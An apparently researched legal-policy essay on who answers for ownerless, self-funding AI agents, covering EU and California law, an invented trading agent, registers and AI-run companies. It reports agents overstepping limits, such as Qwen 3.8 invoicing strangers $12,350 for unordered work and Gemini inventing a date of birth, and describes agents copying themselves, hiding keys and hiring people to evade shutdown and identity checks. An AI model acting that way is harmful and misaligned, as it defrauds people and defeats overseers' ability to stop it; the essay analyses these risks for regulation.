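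Suppose the agent runs its own copy of an open-weight model, which anybody can download, and that a Chinese company trained the model with 5 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 does not cover the company, because it used only half the law's computing threshold. The AI Act's threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. If the company had placed the model on the EU market, the Act would presume a systemic risk, and the company would need a representative in the EU and would have to report serious incidents. But it could not take back copies that people had already downloaded. For a smaller open model, it would have to provide little more than a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

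Someone who slightly retrained that model before building the agent would not become a frontier developer in California, because the definition counts the computing that the person has used or intends to use. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. A state department must review the thresholds every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

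### Why one party rarely has both knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues describe knowledge as divided between developers and users, and give several reasons why it often fails to reach the firm that owes the duty. A developer or supplier may be unaware of a weakness or keep it confidential. The weakness may also appear only when several companies' products interact. The AI Act requires model makers to pass on information, but that information is generic. A developer can document a known bias in its training data, but it cannot predict how the bias will affect a bank in Frankfurt as opposed to one in London.

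They also point out that firms have a perverse incentive to monitor their agents badly, because close monitoring produces evidence that regulators can use against them, while poor monitoring lets them plausibly say that they did not know.

They suggest two ways to bring suppliers under regulation. Regulators could require firms to obtain promises from their AI suppliers, as the FCA already does when firms outsource computing. Suppliers would have to disclose serious problems and give the firm and its regulator access to records. Regulators could also supervise the largest model suppliers directly, using powers like those Mills wanted the FCA to consider widening. Reed and colleagues would judge an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a person in the same situation. They would also replace periodic reviews with monitoring while the agent runs, possibly with a power to suspend it.

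They acknowledge that governments may object to foreign supervision of their companies, and that a supplier could face contradictory rules in different countries. Suppliers will also resist making promises about behaviour they cannot predict. For ownerless agents, the larger weakness is that most of these proposals need a regulated firm to sign the contract and keep the records. Only direct supervision of suppliers would continue after that firm was gone.

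### Should the deployer stay fully responsible?

Many regulators take the simpler view that whoever decides to use an agent should answer for everything it does. The deployer chose the agent and its task, and usually profits from them. Anyone the agent harms needs someone to complain to, and should not have to investigate a chain of suppliers first. The rule also gives businesses a reason to refuse agents they cannot control, and it fits with the personal responsibility of senior managers in British finance.

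Reed and colleagues report that data protection authorities have applied this view consistently. The Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minority groups as suspected fraudsters, causing them severe financial harm. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that uses such a system is responsible when it acts on the output.

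*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, argues that liability should move from the user towards the developer as an agent becomes more autonomous. Its model is the UK's law on self-driving cars. Under that law, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives while it is driving itself. An insurer compensates the victim of an accident and can then recover the money from the company at fault. The paper proposes five levels of autonomy for agents. The user would be mainly liable at the lowest levels, and the developer would bear much more of the liability at the highest.

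The comparison with cars is limited because a carmaker knows that its product will be used for driving, whereas the developer of a general-purpose agent cannot foresee every task. A business could also reduce its liability by choosing the most autonomous setting, which would reward it for supervising less. For agents that a business runs, it seems better to let victims claim against the deployer, which could then recover from a supplier that had hidden a fault.

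That solution fails if there is no deployer. Interface's rule would still make someone liable, because an agent without an operator is at the autonomous end of its scale, where the developer would bear most of the liability. This could compensate victims if the developer was solvent and within a court's reach. It would not stop an agent running on a downloaded model, and it might lead developers to stop publishing open models that many people use harmlessly. Holding developers liable only for failing to take reasonable precautions before release would make that less likely, but some victims would then receive nothing.

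### The five questions applied to AI laws

1. Under the AI Act, the trigger is supplying or using an AI system, and a high-risk purpose adds most of the duties. Under SB 53 it is training a very large model, with further duties for companies that have high revenue.
2. The duty-bearers are providers and deployers in the EU, and developers in California and New York. Business customers of an ownerless agent might count as its deployers.
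3. Large developers are easy to reach, and the AI Act requires many foreign providers to appoint a representative. An anonymous provider is unlikely to appoint one.
4. Developers can test, document and report. They can cut off an agent that rents their model, but not one that runs on a downloaded copy.
5. Fines and reporting duties work against companies that make or use AI. For an abandoned agent on a rented model, the most effective step would be for the developer to close its account, which these laws do not specifically require.

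## A self-funding agent with no owner, taken through each regime

The agent that drafted wills in the last section could keep working only while its fees covered its bills. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Wenjie Qu and colleagues ask what an AI agent would need to fund itself indefinitely. In April 2026 they knew of no agent that fully did so, but they think one is possible in the near term.

### What makes an agent self-sovereign

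Under one definition, a self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and spending its own resources, and that plans, decides and acts online without continuing human participation or real-time oversight. It can change its methods when conditions change, and it can move or copy itself between computers, so no single company can easily shut it down.

Being self-sovereign is different from having no owner. A self-sovereign agent could have an owner who collects its profits, and an abandoned newsletter on one server has no owner but is easy to switch off.

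Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the way there:

1. A tool-assisted agent uses accounts, money and computers that a human sponsor provides. The sponsor can end it at any time.
2. An economically self-sustained agent holds its own money and covers its costs. It still depends on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has.
3. A replication-persistent agent starts copies of itself elsewhere, so losing one copy does not end it.
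4. A fully self-sovereign agent also updates its own strategies and code as markets and defences change.

Two conditions mark the thresholds. To reach the second level, an agent's expected revenue over some period must at least equal its expected operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are, in order, language model use, outside tools, computing and storage, blockchain transaction fees, and failed attempts. To reach the third level, new copies must appear faster than others remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). If hosts remove three copies a month and the agent starts two, the agent eventually disappears, however much each copy earns.

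### What agents earn today

Leading models still lose money when they run businesses alone. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 real online businesses that AI models invented and ran, all at a loss. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five, starting on 30 November with $1,000 per business. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, excluding computing costs. Fable made 11 of the sales, mostly funeral programmes and permit reports for builders, but spent too much on advertising. Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it did very little.

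An earlier test, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), went worse. Seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing from customers and used about $2,800 of computing. When Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 reached the limits on its email accounts, it used the payment company Stripe to send strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. The staff stopped the run and voided the invoices. If the agent had had no owner, only Stripe could have voided them.

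Agents do much better in simulations. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran a simulated coffee roaster for 90 days and averaged $15,925 in net income, for about $42 of model use. But simulations leave out much of what makes real business hard, such as persuading strangers to buy. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models did real office tasks to the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

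These results are weak evidence that self-funding agents are far away. The real-world tests lasted about three days, and every business started without customers. An automated business that already had loyal subscribers when its owner disappeared could fund itself much more easily. Qu and colleagues also point out that an agent need only be profitable in one narrow line of work, and that running costs are falling.

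### Agents with their own wallets, and who stands behind them

An agent also needs a way to hold money. Banks ask for identity documents that software does not have (Xu, 2026, *The Agent Economy*), but anyone or anything that generates a cryptographic key can control a cryptocurrency wallet. Many agents now have wallets. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities in a blockchain registry for agents and 11.6 million payments in 30 days through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. The payments averaged 5.5 cents and totaled $639,049, or about $7.60 for each of the 84,314 sellers.

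The registry overstates how many agents are working. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) classed 0.9 per cent of registrations as genuine, engaged agents, and most of the rest as empty or mass-produced. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) traced 10,000 agents, all registered on one day in January, to 394 owner wallets.

Having a wallet also does not make an agent independent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that a wallet lets an agent pay without human approval, but that whoever runs its model or server can still shut it down. The best-known examples have people behind them:

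- Truth Terminal, a chatbot associated with a cryptocurrency that made it famous, is the work of the researcher Andy Ayrey. According to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he gave it limited autonomy to post on social media.
- Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, describe 3,505 agents that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. Only the agents could choose ordinary trades, but users funded them and set their strategies.
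- Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that hold wallets, issue tokens to pay their costs and create successors, according to Hu and Fangting. They run in sealed hardware from which even the person who launched them cannot extract the keys. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind depend on issuing novelty tokens, which makes their income fragile.
- Automaton, an open-source project from Conway Research, aims for an agent that funds and copies itself and stops existing if it cannot pay. Its creator buys the servers for the cloud service on which automatons run.
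- Manfred, an agent that reportedly obtained its own company and bank account in May 2026, belonged to a developer in Ohio, Justice Conder, according to the blog post Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account*.

The same is true of agents that deal in investments. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined ten prominent projects and found that identifiable teams or DAOs ran all of them. Only three actively traded pooled money. Even when the trades were public, the researchers could not tell whether software or a person had started them. Developers of one leading framework told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

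One case comes closer to an agent of unknown origin. Cryptogenesis' *An AI agent completed two bounties autonomously* (2026) describes an agent called Panini that won two paid research tasks on a platform in May. By the platform's own unverified account, it did not know who ran Panini, but that does not mean Panini had no operator. Panini connected from a rented server, so the hosting company probably had a customer account for it.

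### An invented example: Fernhill

Suppose an agent called Fernhill sells personalised trading advice. It asks customers about their income, savings and tolerance for losses, recommends leveraged bets on cryptocurrency and commodity prices, and places the trades through each customer's own exchange account. It never holds the money customers trade with. Customers pay for the service in a stablecoin, which goes to Fernhill's wallet and covers its bills. All the figures below are invented.

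| Monthly item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fees from 400 customers at $15 each | $6,000 |
| Model use, at $7.50 per customer | –$3,000 |
| Failed attempts, at $1.50 per customer | –$600 |
| Transaction fees, at $1 per customer | –$400 |
| Price data and other tools | –$850 |
| Server | –$250 |
| Surplus | $900 |

Fernhill meets the first condition. Each customer brings in $5 a month after $10 in costs, so Fernhill covers its monthly fixed costs of $1,100 at 220 customers. Its surplus would pay for three more servers, but it runs on one, which puts it at the second level.

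**The launcher is known and keeps a key.** She lives in Ohio, and her key lets her change Fernhill's instructions, withdraw its surplus and stop it. Fernhill therefore has an owner, and the law treats her like any other operator of advisory software. In the United States she is a commodity trading advisor and must register. In the UK she needs authorisation before she can offer the service. She is also responsible under the control tests, provided regulators accept that placing trades through a customer's account counts as exchanging cryptocurrency on the customer's behalf.

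AI law adds few duties. If she offers Fernhill in the EU, she is its provider under the AI Act. Fernhill is not high-risk, so her main duty is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. The large-developer laws do not apply to her, though the company that trained the model may have duties. She can comply with all of this by registering or by switching Fernhill off. A surplus of $10,800 a year would probably not pay for a compliance programme, so she would be wise to switch it off.

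**The launcher is known but gave up control.** She ran Fernhill for three months and then destroyed the key. She is still responsible for those three months, but her position afterwards depends on whether she takes any of the money.

Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which an agent keeps all its revenue, shares a wallet with its developer, or keeps a private wallet and passes on part of any surplus, like a tax. If Fernhill sent its developer 20 per cent of its surplus, she would receive $180 a month. She would arguably be advising for profit under the American definition, and FATF's wording on economic benefit would cover her, although she could not change anything Fernhill did.

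If the launcher takes nothing, nobody meets the control tests. The definition of a trading advisor is also hard to apply to her, because she no longer runs a business. Aiding and abetting, the charge that Commissioner Mersinger preferred in the Ooki case, normally requires that somebody else committed the violation, and Fernhill is not a person. A better fit is the Commodity Exchange Act provision that holds responsible anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a violation if that person, or another, had performed it directly. A launcher who knew that the advice needed registration and set Fernhill going anyway would fit that description quite well.

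She might also have given up control on purpose. Fagan calls this strategic ownership dissolution and quotes Tyler Cowen's worry that people will renounce their AI agents and then enjoy the agents' services tax-free. Giving up control would also avoid licensing costs. A penalty for launching Fernhill would discourage others, but Fernhill would go on advising its 400 customers. Under the AI Act she was its provider, but the Act does not require providers of systems outside the high-risk category to keep a means of stopping them.

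**The launcher is unknown.** Every duty in the other two versions may still exist, but no regulator can name the person who owes it. The best places to look are the records of the model supplier and the hosting company. If those records don't identify the launcher, FATF advises treating the service in practice as unregulated.

Under Fagan's proposed rule for untraceable agents, whoever captured Fernhill would own it and become its duty-bearer. But $900 a month is a poor reward for having to register as its operator. Fagan anticipates that ownership may sometimes cost more than it is worth, and proposes that governments or charities pay bounties for capture. For Fernhill, a bounty for shutting it down would make more sense than one for taking over the business. Doing either would require someone to obtain its keys lawfully, which may be impossible if they are stored in sealed hardware.

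A court might also act against the money, because US prosecutors can sue property directly, without a human defendant, if it is the proceeds of fraud or certain other crimes. Fernhill's wallet would be exposed to such a suit if Fernhill had lied to customers, but much safer if the only fault was that nobody had registered.

### What suppliers and trading partners must do today

In the third version, and in the second once the launcher is no longer involved, stopping Fernhill depends on the companies that serve it. None has a general duty to check whether a customer is an ownerless agent, and their other duties vary widely.

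**The model supplier** sees the most, because every piece of advice passes through its systems. Besides any duties for the model itself, it must not serve people on a sanctions list, but it doesn't have to ask whether a customer holds a financial licence. If it learns that a customer's business is unlawful and deliberately keeps helping, it risks liability for aiding that business. A regulator's letter identifying the account would probably be enough to make it stop, and its terms usually allow it to close the account anyway. But if Fernhill bought access through a service that resells it for cryptocurrency, the supplier might see only the reseller. If Fernhill ran an open-weight model, there would be no supplier for the regulator to contact.

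**The cloud host** can stop a second-level agent completely by shutting down its server. The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosting companies from liability for customers' illegal activity if they don't know about it, or if they act quickly once they do. It also rules out any general duty to monitor customers. US hosts have no comparable duty to act on complaints about unlicensed advice. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, which would help investigators find an unknown launcher but not one who had already given up control.

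**Payment services** have the strictest duties. Banks must identify their customers, including the people who own or control a company, and must watch for and report suspicious transactions. These rules would probably keep Fernhill from opening an account unless somebody lent it an identity. Fernhill avoids them by taking stablecoins. Under the GENIUS Act an issuer could be ordered to freeze the coins, but someone would first have to find Fernhill's wallet, and the issuer usually checks the identity only of people who buy coins from it or redeem them.

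**Exchanges and brokers** deal with Fernhill's customers, who are real people with proper accounts, so an exchange that checks their identities has done what the identity rules require. Another duty comes closer to covering Fernhill itself. The National Futures Association, the US futures industry's self-regulatory body, forbids its members to handle customer business for a non-member who ought to be registered. Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 goes further. If a customer makes an agreement with an authorised firm because of something an unlicensed person said or did in the course of regulated business, the customer can normally get the money back from the firm. In 2021 the Court of Appeal applied this rule against Options, a pension company whose customer had moved his savings on the advice of an unlicensed Spanish broker.

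The British rule gives a firm a strong reason to ask who is sending it business, and it gives the customer somebody to claim from. But it covers what an unlicensed "person" says or does, and the American rule depends on somebody who has to register. If nobody runs Fernhill, a broker could argue that neither applies. Legislators could fix this by extending both rules to automated systems that perform the regulated function. Neither rule would affect trades on a decentralised exchange, where no firm is on the other side.

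### What it would cost to make them police agents

An imperfect choke point can still end an agent. Suppose Fernhill's model supplier closes its account, and the only replacement that will accept it raises its costs from $10 to $13 per customer. Its monthly costs rise to $6,300, so it loses $300 a month and its $2,400 reserve lasts eight months. Qu and colleagues favour measures of this kind, such as watching for unusual purchases of computing power and adding costs to fully automated participation. They concede that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but not impossible.

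Agents also look for ways around a restriction, as Qwen did with its invoices in the Bottleneck Labs test and Grok 4.5 did on a smaller scale. A duty on model suppliers alone would lead agents to use downloaded models, and a duty on banks alone would lead them to use stablecoins. Hosts would also have to act quickly against a third-level agent, or its copies would appear faster than hosts could remove them.

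General monitoring would burden customers who are not ownerless agents. Suppose a supplier has a million business accounts, 100 of which belong to ownerless agents, and uses a test that detects 99 per cent of those agents but wrongly flags 1 per cent of other customers. The test would find 99 agents and flag about 10,000 lawful customers. If the law also fined the supplier for each agent it missed, the supplier would have a strong incentive to close all the flagged accounts. Monitoring would also make small payments more expensive. A check that cost one cent would add 18 per cent to the average x402 payment of 5.5 cents.

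Customers would also lose privacy. To recognise unlicensed advice, a model supplier would have to read its customers' conversations about their finances, and a host would have to inspect servers that customers rent partly for privacy. Identity checks are less intrusive, but they shut out people without documents and may not stop a capable agent. In Hu and Fangting's fictional scenario, an agent hires people to pass the checks for it, and the records then show a verified human owner.

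Some models already do part of this checking. In the Andon Labs test, according to Faisal, Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and Fable refused to enter a false date of birth. Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. A supplier can make it harder for an agent to open accounts in nobody's name by training its model to refuse such things, and it doesn't need to read anyone's messages to do so. An open model offers less protection, because anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away.

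Requiring companies to act on a specific notice seems a better trade-off than requiring them to monitor. A financial regulator would name an account, server or wallet, and the company providing it would have to close or freeze it within days unless somebody contested the order. The lawful owner of a wrongly named account could do that, unlike an agent with no owner. The regulator would still have to find each agent, and a company abroad might ignore the notice.

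### The five questions applied to Fernhill

1. The trigger is a function in all three versions: Fernhill gives personal trading advice for a fee and places the trades.
2. The launcher bears the duties while she holds the key. After she gives it up, she may answer for having launched Fernhill, or for a share of its profits. An unknown launcher owes the same duties in theory.
3. A court can reach a known launcher in Ohio. Otherwise investigators depend on the records of model suppliers, hosts and payment services.
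4. Only someone with a key can register the business or stop it. A launcher who destroyed the key can do neither.
5. An order to stop works against the keyholder. Without one, the useful remedies are closing Fernhill's accounts, freezing its stablecoins and raising its costs until it can no longer pay them, and today's law leaves much of that to the companies' discretion.

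## Proposals to register agents or give them a company

After Fernhill's launcher destroyed her key, a regulator could act only through the companies that served the agent. Some scholars and legislators want to prevent this by ensuring that an agent has a duty-bearer before it starts work. They would register the agent under a responsible person's name, put it inside a company that courts can sue, or treat the agent itself as a legal person.

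### Registration as a condition of doing business

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) proposes national registers for the most advanced AI models and for autonomous agents. Governments already register cars, pesticides, companies and stockbrokers, and can revoke a stockbroker's registration for misconduct. The United States has no such register for AI, while China has registers for algorithms and chatbots.

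She explains how enforcement would work for models under a scheme she first proposed with two colleagues in 2023. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, how large a model was, what data it was trained on and how it performed in tests, but would not have to meet any standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered, like employers who fail to check whether a new worker may work in the country. If the government suspended a registration, buyers would have to stop using the model.

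A similar rule for agents would put a duty on people whom regulators can easily find. A bank that dealt with an unregistered agent would break the law whether or not anyone could identify the agent's owner. Owners would have a reason to register, because businesses would otherwise turn their agents away.

### When a registered agent's owner disappears

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), published in November, sets out a much more detailed design called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). AULA registers each agent against at least one identified person or organisation, so an agent of unclear ownership cannot join the register.

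The responsible person signs documents, written as both legal text and code, that set out what the agent may do and for how long. A separate program, the "legal interlock", checks each legally significant act against those documents. It can allow the act, deny it, refer it to a person or pass the decision to another system. Businesses can run the same checks on agents that approach them.

Suppose a sole trader dies while her registered agent is booking freight for her customers. Under this design, events would probably go as follows:

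1. At first nothing changes. The register still lists the agent as valid, and the interlock approves bookings within the limits she set.
2. A customer asks for a shipment above those limits. The interlock refers the request to the trader, and nobody answers, so the agent cannot make the booking.
3. Her documents reach their expiry dates. The agent's authority ends even if nobody has noticed her death.
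4. The agent tries to book with a shipping line. The line's software asks under whose authority the agent is acting, checks the answer against the register's signed records, and refuses.
5. Her executor can take responsibility for the agent by signing new documents. If nobody does, businesses that check the register keep refusing it.

How long the agent can trade without an owner depends mainly on when its authority expires. If its authority lasts 30 days, it can act for at most 30 days after the last renewal. A shorter period would reduce the risk but would make every living owner renew more often.

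The agent's software would keep running and could still deal with anyone who did not check the records. A business that checked a stored copy might also learn late that someone had revoked an agent's authority.

AULA's registrar would know who stood behind each agent but would keep the names out of the public record. It would refuse new registrations from anyone whose agents' authority had been revoked, which would make it harder to abandon one agent and launch another. The design is still largely untested, and Blycha and colleagues list testing in practice among their open questions. They have also not finished specifying how an agent would prove its authority to a stranger.

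### A company with nobody in it

A company can own property, sign contracts and appear in court, so it could give an agent a lasting legal identity. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone might leave an agent in sole control of one. A person forms a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members, and becomes its only member. She signs an agreement that the company will do whatever the agent decides, and then resigns. Many US states dissolve an LLC left without members for a set period, often 90 days, but Bayern argued that the agreement could override this rule.

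Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said that AI probably could not start an LLC because the process includes various "human touches", according to Government Technology. Bayern's method avoids this problem because a human starts the company and then leaves. A stronger objection is that a judge might refuse to enforce an agreement designed to leave a company with no owners.

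Such a company would be easier to sue than Fernhill, since it would have a name and a registered address. But Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued in 2018 that these "algorithmic entities" would be dangerous. He expected them to do best in crime and other harmful businesses, where having nobody to imprison is an advantage. He also argued that if one state banned them, they could move to another, because states compete for company registrations and some state would always accept them.

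LoPucki also pointed out that American governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, so they could not tell whether software controlled one. A federal law requiring most companies to report their owners would have helped, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

### Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies

Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, is considering a supervised alternative. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), a draft from June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with an AI agent as its manager. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argued for it in *Fortune*. Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, had argued in 2023 that nothing in state law clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company without a human.

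An AIC must have exactly one member. If that member dies, goes bankrupt or (if it is an organisation) dissolves, the AIC dissolves too, and the member's legal representative or a court-appointed receiver can sell the AIC's assets and pay its debts. Bayern's company, by contrast, is meant to outlive its last member.

The draft does not require the member to be human, although news reports often describe the member as the human behind the company. Only organisations can apply to the sandbox, the trial scheme in which all AICs would operate, and the applicant becomes the member. The human would be a "member representative", who acts for the member. The company must supply the representative's contact details, but the draft does not make the representative liable for the company's debts.

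Several other rules address problems from earlier sections:

- **Capital.** The company's assets must exceed its debts by a minimum amount, which the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that amount in cash. The member must top it up when necessary, and the company's creditors can enforce that duty.
- **Liability.** While the company has enough capital, the member is generally not liable for what it does. The member is liable if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let the company work outside its stated purpose when it knew or should have known.
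- **Intent.** The law would presume that an agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. This would remove the difficulty that hacking cases raise, though a state law cannot change the federal hacking statute.
- **Service.** The company must keep a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware to receive lawsuits. If that fails, a plaintiff can deliver the papers to the Secretary of State, so nobody would need a chat box as in the Ooki DAO case.
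- **Stopping.** Applicants must swear that they have the technical ability to terminate their AI agent. The Secretary of State can order the company dissolved.

The draft would weaken some role-based duties by letting the committee that runs the scheme exempt a participant from Delaware licensing rules if the responsible agency agreed. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply. Each test could last at most 24 months. The draft's definitions appear to let an AIC do business only with organisations, so it could not sell advice to private customers as Fernhill does.

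Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reports that nobody had introduced the bill as of mid-November, and that it would keep many of the companies' records from the public. That would make it hard for outsiders to judge whether the test had worked. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the official who would run the scheme promoted it with the founder of a firm building the technology. In October James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

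Argentina's bill would leave more of the risk with a person. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that President Javier Milei proposed "non-human corporations" in June, but the bill that followed requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. A promoter with money would be a better duty-bearer than Delaware's member, but few wealthy people are likely to volunteer.

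### Companies that copy themselves

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argue that AI-run companies could escape much of the law that restrains human-run ones. Markovic (2026) summarises their paper in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. They call these companies machine corporations (M-corps) and imagine thousands of them registered in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises DAOs, while trading in the United States or Europe. In their scenario, when a regulator pursues one M-corp, the group it belongs to challenges the action in court, moves its assets to related companies and forms new companies to hold them.

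*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) takes a more relaxed view of AI-run corporations, arguing that the state already has an off-switch because it can dissolve any corporation it creates. This works for one company with one set of assets. It is a weak answer to Hoel and Aguirre, because the companies they describe can form replacements faster than a court can dissolve them, and can do so in a country the regulator does not govern. Dissolving a company also does not stop the software that ran it.

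Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to name a person who actually controls it and is answerable for its conduct. They also want a national register that links each agent to a human supervisor through an identifier like a car's licence plate, and a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read. They suggest that FATF could update its standards so that banks refuse M-corps as customers. They have not worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another.

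The scenario is a warning, and no such group of companies is known to exist. The real businesses that AI models ran in November 2026 all lost money, so thousands of profitable copies are some way off. But human fraudsters already use chains of shell companies in the same way, and software would make the chains cheaper to maintain.

### Legal personality for the agent itself

A third group of proposals would let a court hold an agent responsible even if nobody had put it in a company. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that legislators can separate. An agent could be sued and lose its working funds to pay a judgment without gaining a vote or a right to welfare. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) distinguishes instrumental reasons for granting legal personality from inherent ones. The reason for an ownerless agent is instrumental, because its victims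 need a party to sue.

The argument for going beyond human responsibility is that people cannot foresee everything their agents will do. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects an agent's acts to a human or company that a court can hold liable. "Thick" identity singles out the agent, even though it can copy itself, so that the law can give it reasons to behave well. The article proposes a new kind of company that AI agents would run.

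Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. They expect this to make people safer, because an AI that profits from trade with humans has something to lose from conflict. Brensing (2026) favours a more limited version, in which AI systems would run operating companies owned by holding companies that people control.

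The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that an agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison, according to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026). The same essay quotes the economist Shruti Rajagopalan as saying that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". Rhee argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that a thing that cannot be subject to duty and accountability should not control a business.

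Legislators could easily answer Harari's point about money by requiring an agent to hold some. Rajagopalan's is harder to answer, because nobody knows whether an agent would reliably change its behaviour to protect its wallet. But if an agent holds $100,000 and a court can seize it, the victims get paid even if the threat of losing the money did not deter the agent. Legal personality is therefore easier to justify as a way to compensate victims than as a way to deter agents.

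Most legislators who have considered legal personhood for AI have rejected it. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for robots, but according to *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026), it has since taken the position that liability for AI requires accountable persons. At least four US states, including Idaho and Utah, prohibit AI personhood. These bans stop a company from blaming an AI "person" for the company's conduct. They do little about AI-run companies because, as Markovic explains, an M-corp is an ordinary company run by software. US states also normally recognise companies formed in other states, so a ban in Idaho would not by itself keep out an AIC from Delaware.

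A ban on legal personhood for AI agents should not prevent a court from seizing an ownerless agent's money, because prosecutors can already sue property without treating it as a person. Personhood would mainly help private victims, who usually cannot bring that kind of suit.

### Agents that never register

All these proposals are weakest against people and agents that ignore them. A person who wants an agent to break the law will not put a name on a register or apply to Delaware's scheme, and an agent that copies itself will not register the copies.

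Hadfield's answer is to make other people refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Employment checks, one of her comparisons, suggest how well this might work. American employers have had to check workers' documents since 1986, but millions of people still work without permission because some employers don't look closely and some documents are false. The checks do keep many of these workers out of large companies. A register of agents might similarly keep unregistered ones away from banks and big retailers, but they could still deal with careless businesses, private customers and other unregistered agents.

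Requiring every shop to reject unregistered agents would also burden lawful users. A student who wrote a small program to buy concert tickets, for example, would need to register it first. A threshold, such as an exemption for agents that spend less than a set amount each month, could reduce this burden, but an agent could stay below it by dividing its business among many copies.

Registration would help most with agents whose owners meant no harm. Someone who registers an automated newsletter and later dies leaves a record, an expiry date and perhaps an executor whom the registrar can contact. Registration would therefore address much of the neglect that produces ownerless agents, though deliberate evaders would not register.

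### Companies with no money to lose

A victim gains little from suing a defendant that has no assets. Suppose an AI-run company can make $50,000 by breaking a rule, with a 10 per cent chance that a regulator catches it and imposes a $300,000 fine. The expected fine is $30,000, so breaking the rule is still profitable. If the company keeps only $20,000 and sends its profits elsewhere as they arrive, the most it can lose is $20,000, and its expected loss falls to $2,000. A human director would also have to consider the risk of prison.

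A minimum capital requirement of $300,000 would make the full fine collectable, but breaking the rule would still be profitable. At those odds, only a fine above $500,000, with enough capital to pay it, would remove the profit. Few small businesses could set aside that much, so strict capital rules would leave AI-run companies mostly to large firms.

Capital requirements are more effective against copying. Forming an ordinary shell company may cost a few hundred dollars, but if each had to hold $100,000, a thousand copies would need $100 million. A country would have to apply the rule to foreign companies that trade there, or the copies would register elsewhere.

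Under Delaware's draft, a member that lets an AIC run short of capital loses its protection from liability. This leaves a gap, because the member may itself be a limited company with few assets. The applicant must prove that it has enough capital when it joins, and the committee would need to keep checking.

It is also hard to decide how much capital is enough. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* would allow no machine except an immutable smart contract to operate without a means of stopping it, because the contract's behaviour is fixed and the most harm it could do can be estimated in advance. An AI agent's behaviour is not fixed, so a reserve that looked generous at launch might cover only a small part of the damage.

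Compulsory insurance could cover harms too large for a company's own reserve. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 million of damage, an insurer might charge somewhat more than $10,000 a year, far less than the cost of setting aside the full million. The insurer would also be a solvent company that victims could find, and it could insist on safeguards before offering cover. If the owner disappeared and the premiums stopped, the policy would lapse, and a register could mark the agent as invalid.

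Insurers may be reluctant to cover AI agents because they have few past claims from which to set a price. In late 2025, several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Many policies also exclude harm that the policyholder intended, so Delaware's presumption that an agent intends the foreseeable results of its acts could give an insurer a reason not to pay. The draft allows but does not require an AIC to buy insurance for the liability that comes with being its member. A law requiring insurance would need to settle whether the presumption applies to claims under the policy.

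### A named human who controls nothing

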